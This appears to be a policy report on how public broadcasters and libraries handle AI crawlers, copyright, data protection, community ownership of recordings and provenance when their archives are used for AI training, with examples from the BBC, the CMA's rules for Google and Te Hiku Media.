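Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce the number of people who visit a site. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and Wharton, two American business schools, in which news publishers that blocked the crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The decline also appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not just a fall in visits from bots. However, publishers choose whether to block, so other differences between those that did and those that didn't may explain part of the fall.

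A publisher can go beyond asking crawlers to stay away and have its network provider refuse their connections. Cloudflare was due to start blocking training crawlers and page fetchers by default for new customers on 15 September 2026, but only on pages with advertisements. A public broadcaster whose pages carry no advertising would have to turn on the block manually. Few news sites could accept blocking Googlebot, Google's search crawler, but Cloudflare said that customers who blocked training would also block Googlebot unless they opted out, because Google uses it for both search and training.

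### Leaving Google's AI summaries

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for its search results and its AI Overviews. A newspaper could keep an article out of AI Overviews by blocking Googlebot, but the article would then drop out of Google's search results too. All 70 publishers in the FT Strategies sample allowed Googlebot at least some access.

Making content available to AI also has drawbacks for publishers. IPPR says that people are almost half as likely to click on a news link when Google shows an AI Overview. Fewer clicks reduce a commercial newspaper's advertising income and give the BBC fewer chances to remind people what the licence fee pays for.

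Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in October 2025 that Google was powerful enough in search to need special rules. On 3 June 2026 it imposed one for publishers, which CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains. Google has to:

- let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers and AI training, without changing how they appear in ordinary search results
- explain how its AI uses their content, and tell them how often users see and click on it in AI answers
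- take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately, with a way for users to reach the original page.

Most of the requirement took effect at the start of December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. Another rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features.

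Control over individual pages could be very useful to a broadcaster. In the EBU's study, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant faults, not counting problems with sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup. A broadcaster could withhold its live page on a disaster while the numbers were still changing and leave its background articles available.

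The requirement doesn't make Google remove material it has already used in training. It also allows Google to use a withheld page that appears in an open dataset, an exception many publishers opposed. The CMA reasoned that its rule didn't need to cover open datasets because anyone can use them. A broadcaster that wants to prevent this use has to keep its pages out of those datasets too, as the BBC tries to do by blocking Common Crawl.

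The BBC and others also wanted separate controls for training and retrieval. Google objected that publishers would then allow retrieval, which brings them readers, but refuse the training that makes the product possible. Google called this "free-riding". The CMA did not require separate controls, partly because it feared that too many controls would confuse publishers. A broadcaster that is happy for Gemini to quote its work but doesn't want Google to train Gemini on it still has to accept both or refuse both.

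Many publishers, including the BBC, would have preferred Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA judged that separate crawlers would be about as effective as better controls, but less proportionate. Some publishers doubt that they can realistically leave AI Overviews, because the summaries are so prominent. The CMA has promised to monitor whether publishers get fair payment, and to bring forward further measures if necessary.

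The new controls could make things worse for the public before they make them better. In IPPR's test, AI Overviews cited the BBC more often than any other tool did, and the BBC can now withdraw from them and stay in Google Search. If it did, the summaries that many people see first would lose one of their main British sources. Such summaries already did worse than chatbots in NPR's test. The CMA hopes the power to withdraw will instead help publishers negotiate deals. Google's reports to the CMA, due every six months in the first year, must include data on how publishers use each control.

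### Withholding material from training

Nearly all of this evidence concerns retrieval. IPPR counted links in answers, the EBU tested assistants that can search the web, and TollBit's latest figures cover page fetchers. None measured what happens to a model that was never trained on a broadcaster's work.

The Reuters Institute warned that blocking could make future models worse at news, but this was a prediction. The loss from one broadcaster's refusal is probably small. In C4, a large collection of web text that Google has used for training, news and media sites supplied 13 per cent of the tokens, and that category included Wikipedia, so any single broadcaster's share can only be small. The loss could be larger if every public broadcaster refused, especially in a language with little other professional journalism.

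A research team could measure the effect in five steps:

1. Prepare three versions of the same corpus. The first includes the public broadcasters' websites. The second leaves those sites out, as an obedient crawler would. The third also leaves out every copy and close paraphrase of their reports that the team can find on other sites. Other news text fills the gaps, so that all three are the same length.
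2. Train models from scratch on each version. An existing base model would not do, because it may already have learned from the broadcasters.
3. Repeat the training at least three times for each version, to allow for chance.
4. Ask the models about stories that only the broadcasters reported, events that many outlets covered, and false claims that the broadcasters had debunked. Ask each question with web search off and then on.
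5. Have people who don't work for the broadcasters mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should record errors, and also whether the model admits when it does not know.

Suppose that, with search off, the first model gets 20 per cent of the answers wrong, the second 21 per cent and the third 30 per cent. The broadcasters' journalism would matter, but robots.txt would do little to withhold it, because the second model learned most of it from copies elsewhere. The results with search on would show how much of the difference retrieval makes up.

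A university could afford to do this only with fairly small models, and the results might not hold for the largest ones. A cheaper test would use existing chatbots with web search turned off. The BBC began blocking AI crawlers in October 2023, so researchers could ask the chatbots about stories that only the BBC reported, some from before that date and some from after. They would also ask similar questions about stories from a broadcaster that never blocked them, because chatbots may know less about recent events in general.

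If correct answers fell from 60 to 45 per cent for the BBC and from 60 to 55 per cent for the other broadcaster, the block might explain the BBC's extra 10-point drop. The researchers would have to choose the second broadcaster carefully, since other sites might copy fewer stories from a smaller one. They would also need models trained well after 2023, or both broadcasters' later stories would be missing from the training data.

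## Who has the right to decide

A broadcaster that blocks AI crawlers could unblock them in an afternoon, but licensing its archive for training would take much longer, because broadcasters often own the tapes without owning the rights to everything on them. Libraries have a similar problem with the publications they receive under legal deposit. Some of the people with the strongest interest in a recording, such as the speaker's grandchildren, may have no copyright in it.

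### One old drama

Suppose an independent company made a six-part drama for the BBC in 2005 about the closure of a shipyard. The BBC still has a perfect copy, and an AI company wants it because the actors speak with strong regional accents. At least six groups may have a claim.

| Who | What they may control |
|---|---|
| The BBC | Its own broadcasts of the series, and any rights that its contract with the producer gave it |
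| The independent producer | The copyright in the filmed series, unless it has sold this |
| The writer | The script, except for the uses that the writer's contract covers |
| The actors | Their performances |
| The composer, songwriters and musicians | The music, the words, the recordings and the playing on them |
| Real shipyard workers, seen in old news film in the first episode | Usually no copyright, but perhaps some rights under data protection law |

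The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that different people may own the tune, the lyrics and the recording of a single pop song, and that the performers have rights of their own. Authors and performers also have moral rights, which include the right to object to derogatory treatment of their work. They can waive these rights but can't transfer them, so a writer who hasn't waived them may still object to such treatment after a producer has bought all the other rights.

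Most of the answers are in the contracts, which the BBC also has to find. An AI company doesn't need the writer's agreement if the writer gave up all rights for every possible use, but it probably does if the contract covers only broadcasts, repeats and DVDs. Hardly anyone in 2005 was negotiating over language models, and lawyers could disagree about whether a phrase such as "all media" covers training, since training a model does not show the programme to anybody.

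A developer can avoid some claims by using less of the material. A version without the music and the news film would still contain the script and the performances. A transcript would also leave out the actors' voices, but it would lose their accents and would not weaken the writer's claim.

Matt Brittin, the BBC's director general, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in July 2026 that he had been surprised on arrival to find that the BBC does not control the rights in most of what it broadcasts. He had grown up when it made everything itself and could exploit its own archive. The rules later changed to create an independent production sector, and the BBC now commissions much of its drama and entertainment from other companies. Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, who used to run such a company, told the MPs, "The BBC commissions, but I own the rights."

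These rights limit even ordinary plans. Brittin would love to sell access to iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, to people abroad, but said that complex rights in the programmes make it impossible. Even in Britain, the BBC no longer has the right to stream some of the programmes it commissioned. Brittin and Shah were talking about viewers, not AI companies, but a broadcaster that lacks the right to stream a drama on its own service is unlikely to have the right to license it for training.

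Both men want the BBC to keep more of the rights when it commissions programmes. This would apply to future programmes, but to existing ones only if their producers agreed to new contracts. It would also leave producers with fewer rights. Shah credits their ownership of rights with building one of the world's best independent sectors, though he added that some of these companies have merged into groups with larger turnovers than the BBC's.

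The rights to news are simpler. According to Brittin, the BBC produces its own news, from the journalists to the trucks. A broadcaster that wanted to license material quickly would therefore probably start with news, after removing footage from agencies and freelancers. But most of the private individuals in a broadcaster's archive appear in its news footage.

### What a deposit library may do

Legal deposit gives a library a copy of a work without giving it the copyright. For a printed book, the library is then in much the same position as anyone else who owns a copy. It can lend the book, and it can scan and publish the text once the copyright has expired.

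British law is stricter about electronic books, journals and websites. Under section 7 of the UK Parliament's *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003*, a library may not use, copy, lend or transfer a deposited electronic work, or even dispose of it, unless regulations allow this. Anyone who loses money because a library breaks the rule can sue. The UK government's *Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* then set out what readers can have:

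- They can read a work on the library's premises, but only one person in each library can have it on screen at a time.
- They have to wait at least seven days after an online work arrives. The copyright owner can ask for a delay of up to three years, and then for another, if it can show that reading would unreasonably harm its interests.
- They can get a copy for non-commercial research or private study after signing a declaration. If the work can be printed, the copy has to be on paper unless the copyright owner agrees otherwise.

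People outside the libraries can search the catalogue online but can't open the works, according to the Agency for the Legal Deposit Libraries' *User access*. These arrangements would be of no use to an AI company that wanted 10,000 recent e-books, and a university team could take away only printouts.

The library itself has a little more freedom, because it may use deposited works for its own non-commercial research on any subject. That might cover an experiment in which the British Library trained a small model on e-books to see whether the text improved the model. But the Act lists "using" and "copying" as separate activities, and the research rule mentions only use. Training normally makes copies that last longer than a moment, so the library would need legal advice even for this experiment. Building a model for companies to use would be much harder to describe as the library's own non-commercial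 research.

Section 7 also applies whether or not a work is in copyright. Even if Parliament created a broad copyright exception for AI training, the libraries could not hand over their electronic deposits without new regulations.

The rules are this strict because publishers have to supply the copies without payment. When the regulations went to Parliament, deposit libraries and publishers jointly said that the rules would create a national archive "in a way that does not prejudice publishers' commercial interests" (JCLD's *Non-Print Legal Deposit regulations laid before parliament* (2013)). A library that passed deposited e-books to a developer would compete with the publishers' own licences, using copies the law had made those publishers supply. Publishers would then have good reason to oppose every extension of legal deposit, and the historical record would suffer.

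British deposit law excludes works that consist only of sound or film, so it doesn't cover television and radio. The French and Norwegian systems do, but they give their institutions no general right to license what they collect. France's INA can sell material from only about a tenth of its hours, and Norway's national library needed an agreement with rights holders before it could train its public models on newspapers it already held.

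### The European Union's two exceptions

Copyright law has exceptions that let people copy a work without permission, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive includes two for text and data mining. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026) explains how they differ.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
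| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |
| Payment to the owner | None | None |

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, heritage institutions include libraries, museums and archives, and the preamble adds public broadcasters for their archives. A broadcaster in an EU country could therefore copy its own old dramas to study how regional accents have changed, even if it could no longer find the writers. It could not rely on Article 3, the directive's exception for research, to supply the same dramas to a company for a commercial product. It is less clear whether Article 3 covers a library that trains a model for research and then publishes it for anyone to use. The copying may have been lawful research, but a court might ask whether research was really the purpose.

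Article 4, the one that matters to most AI companies, lets a company mine any work it can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the owner must do this in a machine-readable form, usually robots.txt. Neither article obliges anyone to hand over a work, so a broadcaster does not have to opt out to protect tapes in its vault if companies have no lawful access to them.

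Once copies are in circulation, however, it is unclear whether an opt-out covers those a developer collected before the owner objected, whether it follows the work to other websites, and what happens if the producer of the shipyard drama agrees to let developers use it and the writer doesn't. Many of these questions came up in the UK government's consultation on a similar rule. Rights holders generally wanted an opt-out to apply to a work wherever it appears, while AI companies preferred a signal at the place where they collect it. OpenAI warned that under the rights holders' approach, every new training run would need another legal review, followed by removals and retraining.

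These exceptions may not cover generative AI. Jensen, a Danish politician who wrote the report for a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, stresses that the EU adopted them before generative AI arrived. They must also meet an international test, which bars exceptions that conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A newspaper that sells training licences can argue that free training does both. The committee's draft resolution asks governments to declare that the exceptions do not apply to AI training, but the Council of Europe is separate from the EU and can't change the directive.

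Courts in Hamburg have so far been more favourable to developers, holding that Article 4 can cover the copying involved in assembling a training dataset. A photographer had brought the case against LAION, which publishes collections of links to images with captions. National judges have referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, and in March 2026 the UK government still described several aspects of the exceptions as unclear. A broadcaster in the EU that objects to training would be unwise to rely on Jensen's view and should make its reservation in a machine-readable form.

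### Britain and Australia

British copyright law has no general exception for AI training. Researchers may mine works they can lawfully access, but only for non-commercial research. Another exception covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes, but it has so many conditions that it is unlikely to cover a whole training run. A company that copies BBC programmes in London to train a commercial model therefore normally needs permission.

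The UK government had wanted to add a copyright exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Of the respondents to its consultation, 3 per cent supported this, 10 per cent wanted no change, and 81 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in all cases. Many of the 11,520 responses used template letters, so the percentages reflect how well creators had organised more than they reflect public opinion. Still, the government dropped its preference in March 2026 and said it would not reform the law until it was confident the changes would work. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* describes the core of the law as unchanged for now.

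Ministers are still considering narrower exceptions, such as for scientific research or online safety. Library and archive groups want the existing research exception to cover partnerships with companies, which the non-commercial rule makes difficult. This change could help a national library work with a start-up on reading damaged newspapers, but it would not help a company that only wanted the newspapers for its chatbot.

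Australia's government announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception, though it would keep working with the creative industries and AI companies. The ABC and SBS have since urged Parliament not to introduce such an exception.

Copyright owners in Britain and Australia formally have more control than those in the EU, but copyright law applies where the copying takes place. The largest developers told the UK government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States. American law allows "fair use" of copyright works without permission, and the main issue in most of the more than 70 AI copyright cases reportedly filed there is whether fair use covers training. If the developers win, a British writer's refusal will have little effect on training done in the United States.

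A British copyright owner might instead object when the finished model arrives in Britain. Getty Images tried this against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court accepted that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a protected work, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. The case was under appeal in March 2026. A court in Munich, by contrast, took an OpenAI model's output of song lyrics as evidence that the model had memorised them. An owner has a much better case if they can get a model to reproduce a script than if they can only show that it was trained on the script.

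### Private people in old news

Suppose a local newspaper reported in 1991 that a 23-year-old nurse, whom it named, had been in court for shoplifting. She never offended again and still lives in the town. The newspaper owns the article, so copyright law gives her no say in whether it licenses thirty years of back issues to an AI company, though data protection law might.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people, even if a newspaper has already published it. In *Journalism as Data*, Bouché and Steketee (2026) examine what this means for publishers that license their archives to language model developers. They think publishers should carefully review their own position before signing, and they focus on three matters.

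One question is who is responsible. The newspaper decides to supply the articles and the developer decides how to train on them, so both may have duties towards the nurse. Another question is whether the use is lawful. The GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where they are necessary to protect free expression. These exemptions allow a reporter to write about a court case without the defendant's consent. They are much harder to apply when the newspaper sells the report to a company whose chatbot writes cover letters. They would more plausibly cover a search tool for the newspaper's own journalists.

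The third is transparency. People have a right to know what organisations do with information about them, but a newspaper can't write to everyone it has named since 1950. It would probably put a notice on its website, which the nurse would probably never see.

Reusing old news can be a separate wrong even when publishing it was lawful. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of a Spanish man who wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about his debts. The newspaper could keep the notices in its archive, but Google could be required to remove the links from searches for his name. A chatbot that answers a question about a nurse by bringing up an old report of shoplifting does much the same harm.

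If an AI company only retrieves articles from the archive, the newspaper can delete the nurse's name and the next answer will leave it out. A model trained on the archive is harder to correct and, worse, may attach her name to someone else's crime.

An archive could leave out court reports and stories about illness or children, or use a program to remove names before supplying the text. But neighbours would still recognise "the young nurse from the cottage hospital", and in a radio interview the voice may identify the speaker. Removing names can also make recordings less useful, since a speech recogniser must be trained on names to recognise them. Choosing older material works better because the GDPR does not cover the dead, so a library that starts with newspapers from the 1890s avoids nearly all of these problems.

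### Te Hiku Media

Copyright and data protection law deal mainly with the rights of particular people and companies. Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, works from the idea that a recording can also belong to a community. Five Māori tribes collectively own the charity, which has been archiving its broadcasts since 1990.

By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so the station wanted a speech recogniser for Māori. To gather training data, it held a competition for Māori community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most.

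helentodd (2022), in *Chicken-and-egg problem*, describes what happened next. One woman, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases, and within ten days the station had 310 hours of speech. Komen recalled the promise that came with the request: "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

Over the following years, Te Hiku increased the recogniser's training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). The often-quoted figure of 92 per cent accuracy is broadly consistent with this. Accuracy is 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). The station measured the error rate on sentences that its own staff had put together,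 so the recogniser might do better or worse on other people's recordings.

Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku, also give an example of why it matters who makes the decisions. Many people in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. A new version of the recogniser had a lower error rate overall but had started to transcribe this pronunciation wrongly. It turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had trained the recogniser to write every *h* sound as an *h*.

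Te Hiku's language specialists could stop the release of the new version, and they did. A company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released it. The team then added about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificially combined Māori and English, which fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

Te Hiku Media shares its tools under a *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, licence. The *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription service leaves the guardianship of any recording with the person or group that submitted it. They may let Te Hiku use the recording to improve the service, if this is consistent with the customs that apply to it. The licence also forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025).

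The station has turned down outside companies that wanted its recordings. It could hardly sell them after the promise it made to people like Komen, and it also had historical reasons to refuse. Leoni and colleagues describe more than 150 years of deliberate attempts to take the language away from Māori, and accuse large technology companies of building poor tools from data that they often obtained unethically. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article about the station, describes communities that are wary because outsiders have often used Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or recognition.

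New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, has accepted conditions of this kind. *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) announced that RNZ would share Māori recordings for Te Hiku's tools. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings or reuse them in ways the parties have not agreed. The terms also call for a check on how well the tools handle dialects and names that are no longer in use. RNZ shared only unrestricted material that it had already broadcast, so it seems to have added these conditions out of respect for the recordings rather than because copyright required them.

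### Community authority and public access

Keeping such recordings closed has drawbacks. Māori who live far from Kaitāia, and anyone learning the language, may spend more time with ChatGPT than with Te Hiku's tools, and they would benefit if ChatGPT handled Māori better. Outside researchers can't easily check the station's results without its data. The speech project also received public money through a grant from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund.

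The source of the money for the speech research weakens the last objection. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) traces it to a claim over radio spectrum under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Mahelona helps to run Te Hiku and has an interest in describing the funding this way. But if the money was redress for something the state had taken, it would be odd for the state to demand the results in return.

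The best argument for the station is that an open corpus might never have existed. People recorded 310 hours in ten days partly because they trusted Te Hiku to look after the recordings. If they had expected the recordings to end up with an American company, some would surely not have taken part. A government that forced the station to publish them would make the next corpus much harder to collect.

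It is less clear who speaks for the community. Te Hiku answers to five tribes in the far north, but people all over New Zealand speak Māori and have contributed recordings. Keegan, a researcher, has a model that speaks Māori. Instead of releasing it publicly, Keegan is talking to three other tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, about becoming its guardians. They are the tribes of Katipa, who took part in the project. This ties authority to the people behind a particular voice, which seems more workable than asking one organisation to decide for a whole language. The tribes could still disagree, or a speaker's grandchildren could want something their elders do not.

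Consent is also harder to establish for old recordings than for new ones. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent. That is easy to believe of the competition entries, but people interviewed in 1992 can't have agreed to AI training, so the station, the family or the tribe has to decide for them. National broadcasters have the same problem, and their connection to the families is usually much weaker.

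A community's claim is strongest where people made a recording under a promise, or where the recording contains knowledge never meant for everyone. Leoni and colleagues say that some Indigenous knowledge is not open and that Te Hiku shares it only with those who should have it. An institution that holds such a recording should ask the community before giving it to anyone, even if the copyright has expired.

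The claim is much weaker for works that their authors published for anyone to buy. The newspapers that New Zealand's national library contributed to Common Corpus include articles in Māori. The writers were addressing the public, though a descendant of one of them might well dislike the articles' use in training. A right for descendants to withdraw published work would also be hard to limit. Governments could use the same argument to keep embarrassing parts of a national archive closed, saying that they were protecting the culture.

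## What a public mandate requires of training data

Even after clearing every right in a recording, a broadcaster must decide whether supplying it to AI developers serves the purposes the public pays for. Most statements of those purposes were written with programmes and publications in mind. According to DCMS's *Britain's Story* (2025), the British government's Green Paper (consultation document) on the BBC's future, the corporation's mission is to serve "all audiences" with "impartial, high-quality and distinctive outputs and services". Such duties need some interpretation before they can be applied to a training corpus, and a few are poorly suited to one.

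### Universality

If programmes should have something for everyone, a corpus made from them should presumably cover the country's languages, regions and social groups. The BBC broadcasts in Welsh, Gaelic, Irish and Ulster-Scots as well as English. Its charter requires it to support minority languages through partners such as the Welsh broadcaster S4C, and the government is considering whether to define that commitment more explicitly.

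The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much of each language to include. Suppose the BBC released 10,000 hours of speech, divided among languages in proportion to their speakers. Recent censuses counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers in Wales and 70,000 Gaelic speakers in Scotland, out of about 67 million people in the UK. Welsh would get about 80 hours and Gaelic about 10. Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recogniser still got 27 per cent of words wrong even when trained on about 400 hours.

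It would make more sense to base the requirement on results. The BBC could test a speech recogniser on each language and accent, publish the error rate for each, and add recordings for those with the highest rates.

The duty of universality is a weak argument for broad coverage in training data in one respect, because it concerns who can use a service. A Gaelic speaker on Lewis does not benefit just because a corpus contains her neighbour's voice, and a tool trained on other people's Gaelic might serve her well. Coverage of social groups is also hard to measure, because archives rarely recorded a speaker's religion or ethnicity, and guessing either from a voice would be worse than leaving the field blank.

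### Accuracy

When a broadcaster finds a mistake, it issues a correction in a later programme or adds a note to the web page. The archive keeps the original because historians need to know what audiences heard. A developer who copies the whole archive gets the false report and the correction as two unrelated documents. If other programmes repeated the mistake for a week, the corpus may contain ten copies of the error and one correction.

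An institution can give every item a permanent identifier and publish a list of the items it has corrected or withdrawn. Developers would check the list before each training run, replace corrected items and delete withdrawn ones. Norway's newspapers already keep a removal list for the National Library, though it covers only deletion.

Dates matter as much as corrections because accurate statements can go out of date. "Harold Wilson is prime minister" was accurate in 1975, so nobody will issue a correction. A developer can put the date at the top of each document so that the model may learn when a statement was true. Drama also needs a label, because accuracy rules allow characters in programmes such as *EastEnders* to say things that are false.

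A model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus can still give false answers, because it can combine true sentences into a false one. A broadcaster that cares about the accuracy of chatbot answers therefore has to test those answers as well as its own files.

### Impartiality

Impartiality rules govern how a broadcaster treats controversial subjects, but they can't make an old collection impartial, because earlier staff decided what to film, what to keep and how to describe it.

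The BBC reused expensive videotape and threw away film until the late 1970s, and more than 90 episodes of *Doctor Who* are still missing. Routine regional programmes were probably even less likely to survive than a popular drama.

Some recordings are misleading in ways that a catalogue may not reveal. From 1988 to 1994 the British government banned broadcasters from airing the voices of representatives of Sinn Féin and several other organisations linked to the conflict in Northern Ireland. Broadcasters got round the ban by having actors speak the words. A clip labelled "Gerry Adams" in a speech corpus may therefore contain an actor's voice instead of the politician's.

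Other imbalances are visible only across large amounts of material. INA's researchers used software to analyse about 700,000 hours of French radio and television and reported in 2019 that women spoke for about half as long as men.

Clearing the rights can skew the selection further. Since the BBC controls more of the rights in its news than in its drama, the corpus it could license most easily would be mostly news. It would include plenty of speech from politicians and reporters, and from members of the public talking about events such as a fire or a redundancy, but little everyday conversation.

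An institution can disclose all this by publishing how many hours were broadcast, how many survive, and how many it digitised, cleared and kept after filtering, so that the loss at each stage is visible by decade, region and language. A buyer of INA's recordings, for example, needs to know that the part on sale is only about a tenth of the collection and may not be typical of French broadcasting.

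Disclosure does not guarantee impartiality, since an institution could publish every detail of a slanted selection. But correcting the slant is also an editorial decision. Removing sexist jokes from 1970s comedy might improve a homework helper but would ruin the corpus for a historian of comedy. A public body would usually do better to label such material and let users decide whether to remove it, as Harvard's group does with most of the unwanted text in its books.

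### Preservation and access

A library that must preserve publications should let people cite and rebuild the datasets it makes from them. It should give each release a version number and keep both a list of its contents and the programs that processed them. The list should include a checksum for every file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A list of a million identifiers and checksums takes up roughly 100 megabytes, so the library can store the list instead of a full copy of every version if it still has the source files and can run the programs again.

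If a library deletes an article in response to a privacy request, nobody can exactly rebuild earlier versions of a dataset that included it. The library can mark the item as missing and, where the law allows, keep a closed copy for authorised researchers. Its preservation duty strictly covers the published article and not every dataset derived from it, but experiments that used the dataset are of little use to later researchers if they cannot repeat them.

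A mandate to provide access implies non-exclusive terms, which EU law already partly requires of libraries, museums and archives. The 2019 Open Data Directive generally bans exclusive deals over the reuse of public bodies' material, but a company that pays for digitisation can have exclusive rights, generally for no more than ten years. The directive does not cover works whose copyright belongs to third parties, or anything that public service broadcasters hold. A broadcaster therefore has to rely on its own mandate, which guarantees access for viewers and listeners but barely covers companies.

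Non-exclusive wording may not be enough either. A developer that gets the files a year before its rivals, or gets clean transcripts while they get raw tape, has much of the benefit of an exclusive deal.

### One bulletin from 1975

Suppose a broadcaster wants to release a regional news bulletin from March 1975. The programme lasted 25 minutes. Nobody recorded the studio, so the newsreader's 11 minutes survive only as a typed script, but the archive has a reel with the 14 minutes of film shown in between:

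- six minutes on a dock strike
- three minutes of foreign news from an agency
- three minutes of football with music
- two minutes on a court case.

At each step, the archive adds to the provenance record, which shows where the item came from, who made it, who holds rights in it and how it has been altered.

| Step | What the archive does | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Scans the film and the script | Identifiers for the originals and the new files; date, equipment and operator; checksums; a note that no studio recording survives |
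| Transcription | Runs speech recognition on the film and text recognition on the script | Program and version; which passages a person checked; a label separating the script from speech, since newsreaders depart from scripts |
| Cataloguing | Splits the bulletin into items, identifies speakers and places, and keeps the 1975 description beside a new one | Start and end of each item; who wrote each description, and when |
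| Rights check | Clears its own reports and holds back the agency film and the football | Owner, contract and permitted uses for each item |
| Removal request | Agrees to leave out the court case after the man acquitted in it objects | Request, reason and decision in a closed part of the record; only a marker in the public part |
| Release | Publishes the dock strike film, its transcript and most of the script in version 1.0 | Version number, licence, checksums and a list of what is missing |

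The archive releases six of the 14 minutes of film. It also has to cut the newsreader's introduction to the court case from the script, because it includes the man's name. The record makes this easier because it links the film of each story to the matching lines of the script.

Now suppose a docker's daughter notices that the transcript has her father saying "we can accept" the offer when he said "we can't accept" it. The archive corrects the line, publishes version 1.1 and uses the record to find anything made from the faulty transcript, such as a Welsh translation. A developer with version 1.0 can compare the two lists and replace one passage, but only if it kept the identifiers when it merged the transcript with other text and removed duplicates. A licence should require developers to keep the identifiers, because they have little need of them for training.

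Software can generate much of the record. Many libraries already use a standard called PREMIS to log what they do to digital files. The rights check takes more human effort. If someone spent 20 minutes on each bulletin, ten years of nightly news would take more than 1,200 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. An archive with less money could release only the reports its own staff made, and say so.

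### What the EU makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers fill in a template from the European Commission, in which they have to:

- name the large public datasets they used
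- name their crawlers, say when these collected data, and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content taken (smaller companies can list fewer)
- say whether they licensed material from rights holders, and of what kinds
- say whether they used data from their customers or text generated by other models
- describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and the Commission should take account of trade secrets. Such a summary can give a broadcaster some useful clues. For example, if the broadcaster's main website supplied a lot of text, its domain should be listed.

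However, the summary would not show what happened to the dock strike report. If the developer licensed it, the template requires the developer to state that licences exist, but not to name the archive. If the report came from a large open corpus, the developer names the corpus, and the broadcaster has to search it. If a crawler took the transcript from a website, the summary may list the domain but not the page. The summary gives the total amount of text only in broad bands, so a developer that trained on 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion.

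British rights holders have a similar problem. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*, a House of Lords committee found that limited transparency leaves them unsure whether developers have used their work, and unable to enforce their rights when developers have used it.

A public list of every item would be enormous, and it could expose the names of people in old court reports. A search service would be more practical. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, already has one for its open OLMo models called OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match the model's answer word for word. A broadcaster could ask a commercial developer for something narrower, such as a private service that accepts an item's identifier and lists the training runs that included it.

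### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of origin attached to a file. The BBC founded the coalition behind the main standard, C2PA, with Adobe, Microsoft and others. To sign the dock strike film, the archive's software computes a checksum of the file, adds statements such as who scanned it and when, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the signature belongs to the archive and that nobody has altered the file since.

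Before training, a developer can use the credentials to confirm that it has the archive's own copy and not a doctored version from a video site. The credentials can also record whether the owner permits AI training. This record stays with the file, whereas robots.txt applies only to a website.

But a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the archive gets the date wrong, the credentials will preserve the wrong date. Websites often strip the credentials when someone uploads a file, and a developer can ignore any terms they contain about training. An invisible watermark can help people find a lost record, but it can't make anyone follow the terms in that record.

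During training, the link to the file disappears. A developer might extract the sound, cut it into 30-second pieces and convert them into numbers, none of which would match the archive's checksum. The developer can keep the credentials in its own logs, but the finished model doesn't contain them. If the model later generates speech, new credentials could identify the model as the source but could not show how much a docker recorded in 1975 contributed to it. With retrieval, the developer can keep the original file and its credentials together and show both to the user.

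### The BBC's next charter

Britain is deciding what the BBC will have to do under its next charter, which begins on 1 January 2028. On 8 December 2026, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said the White Paper setting out the government's preferred policy would appear before Christmas, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026). Most of the public argument has been about the licence fee.

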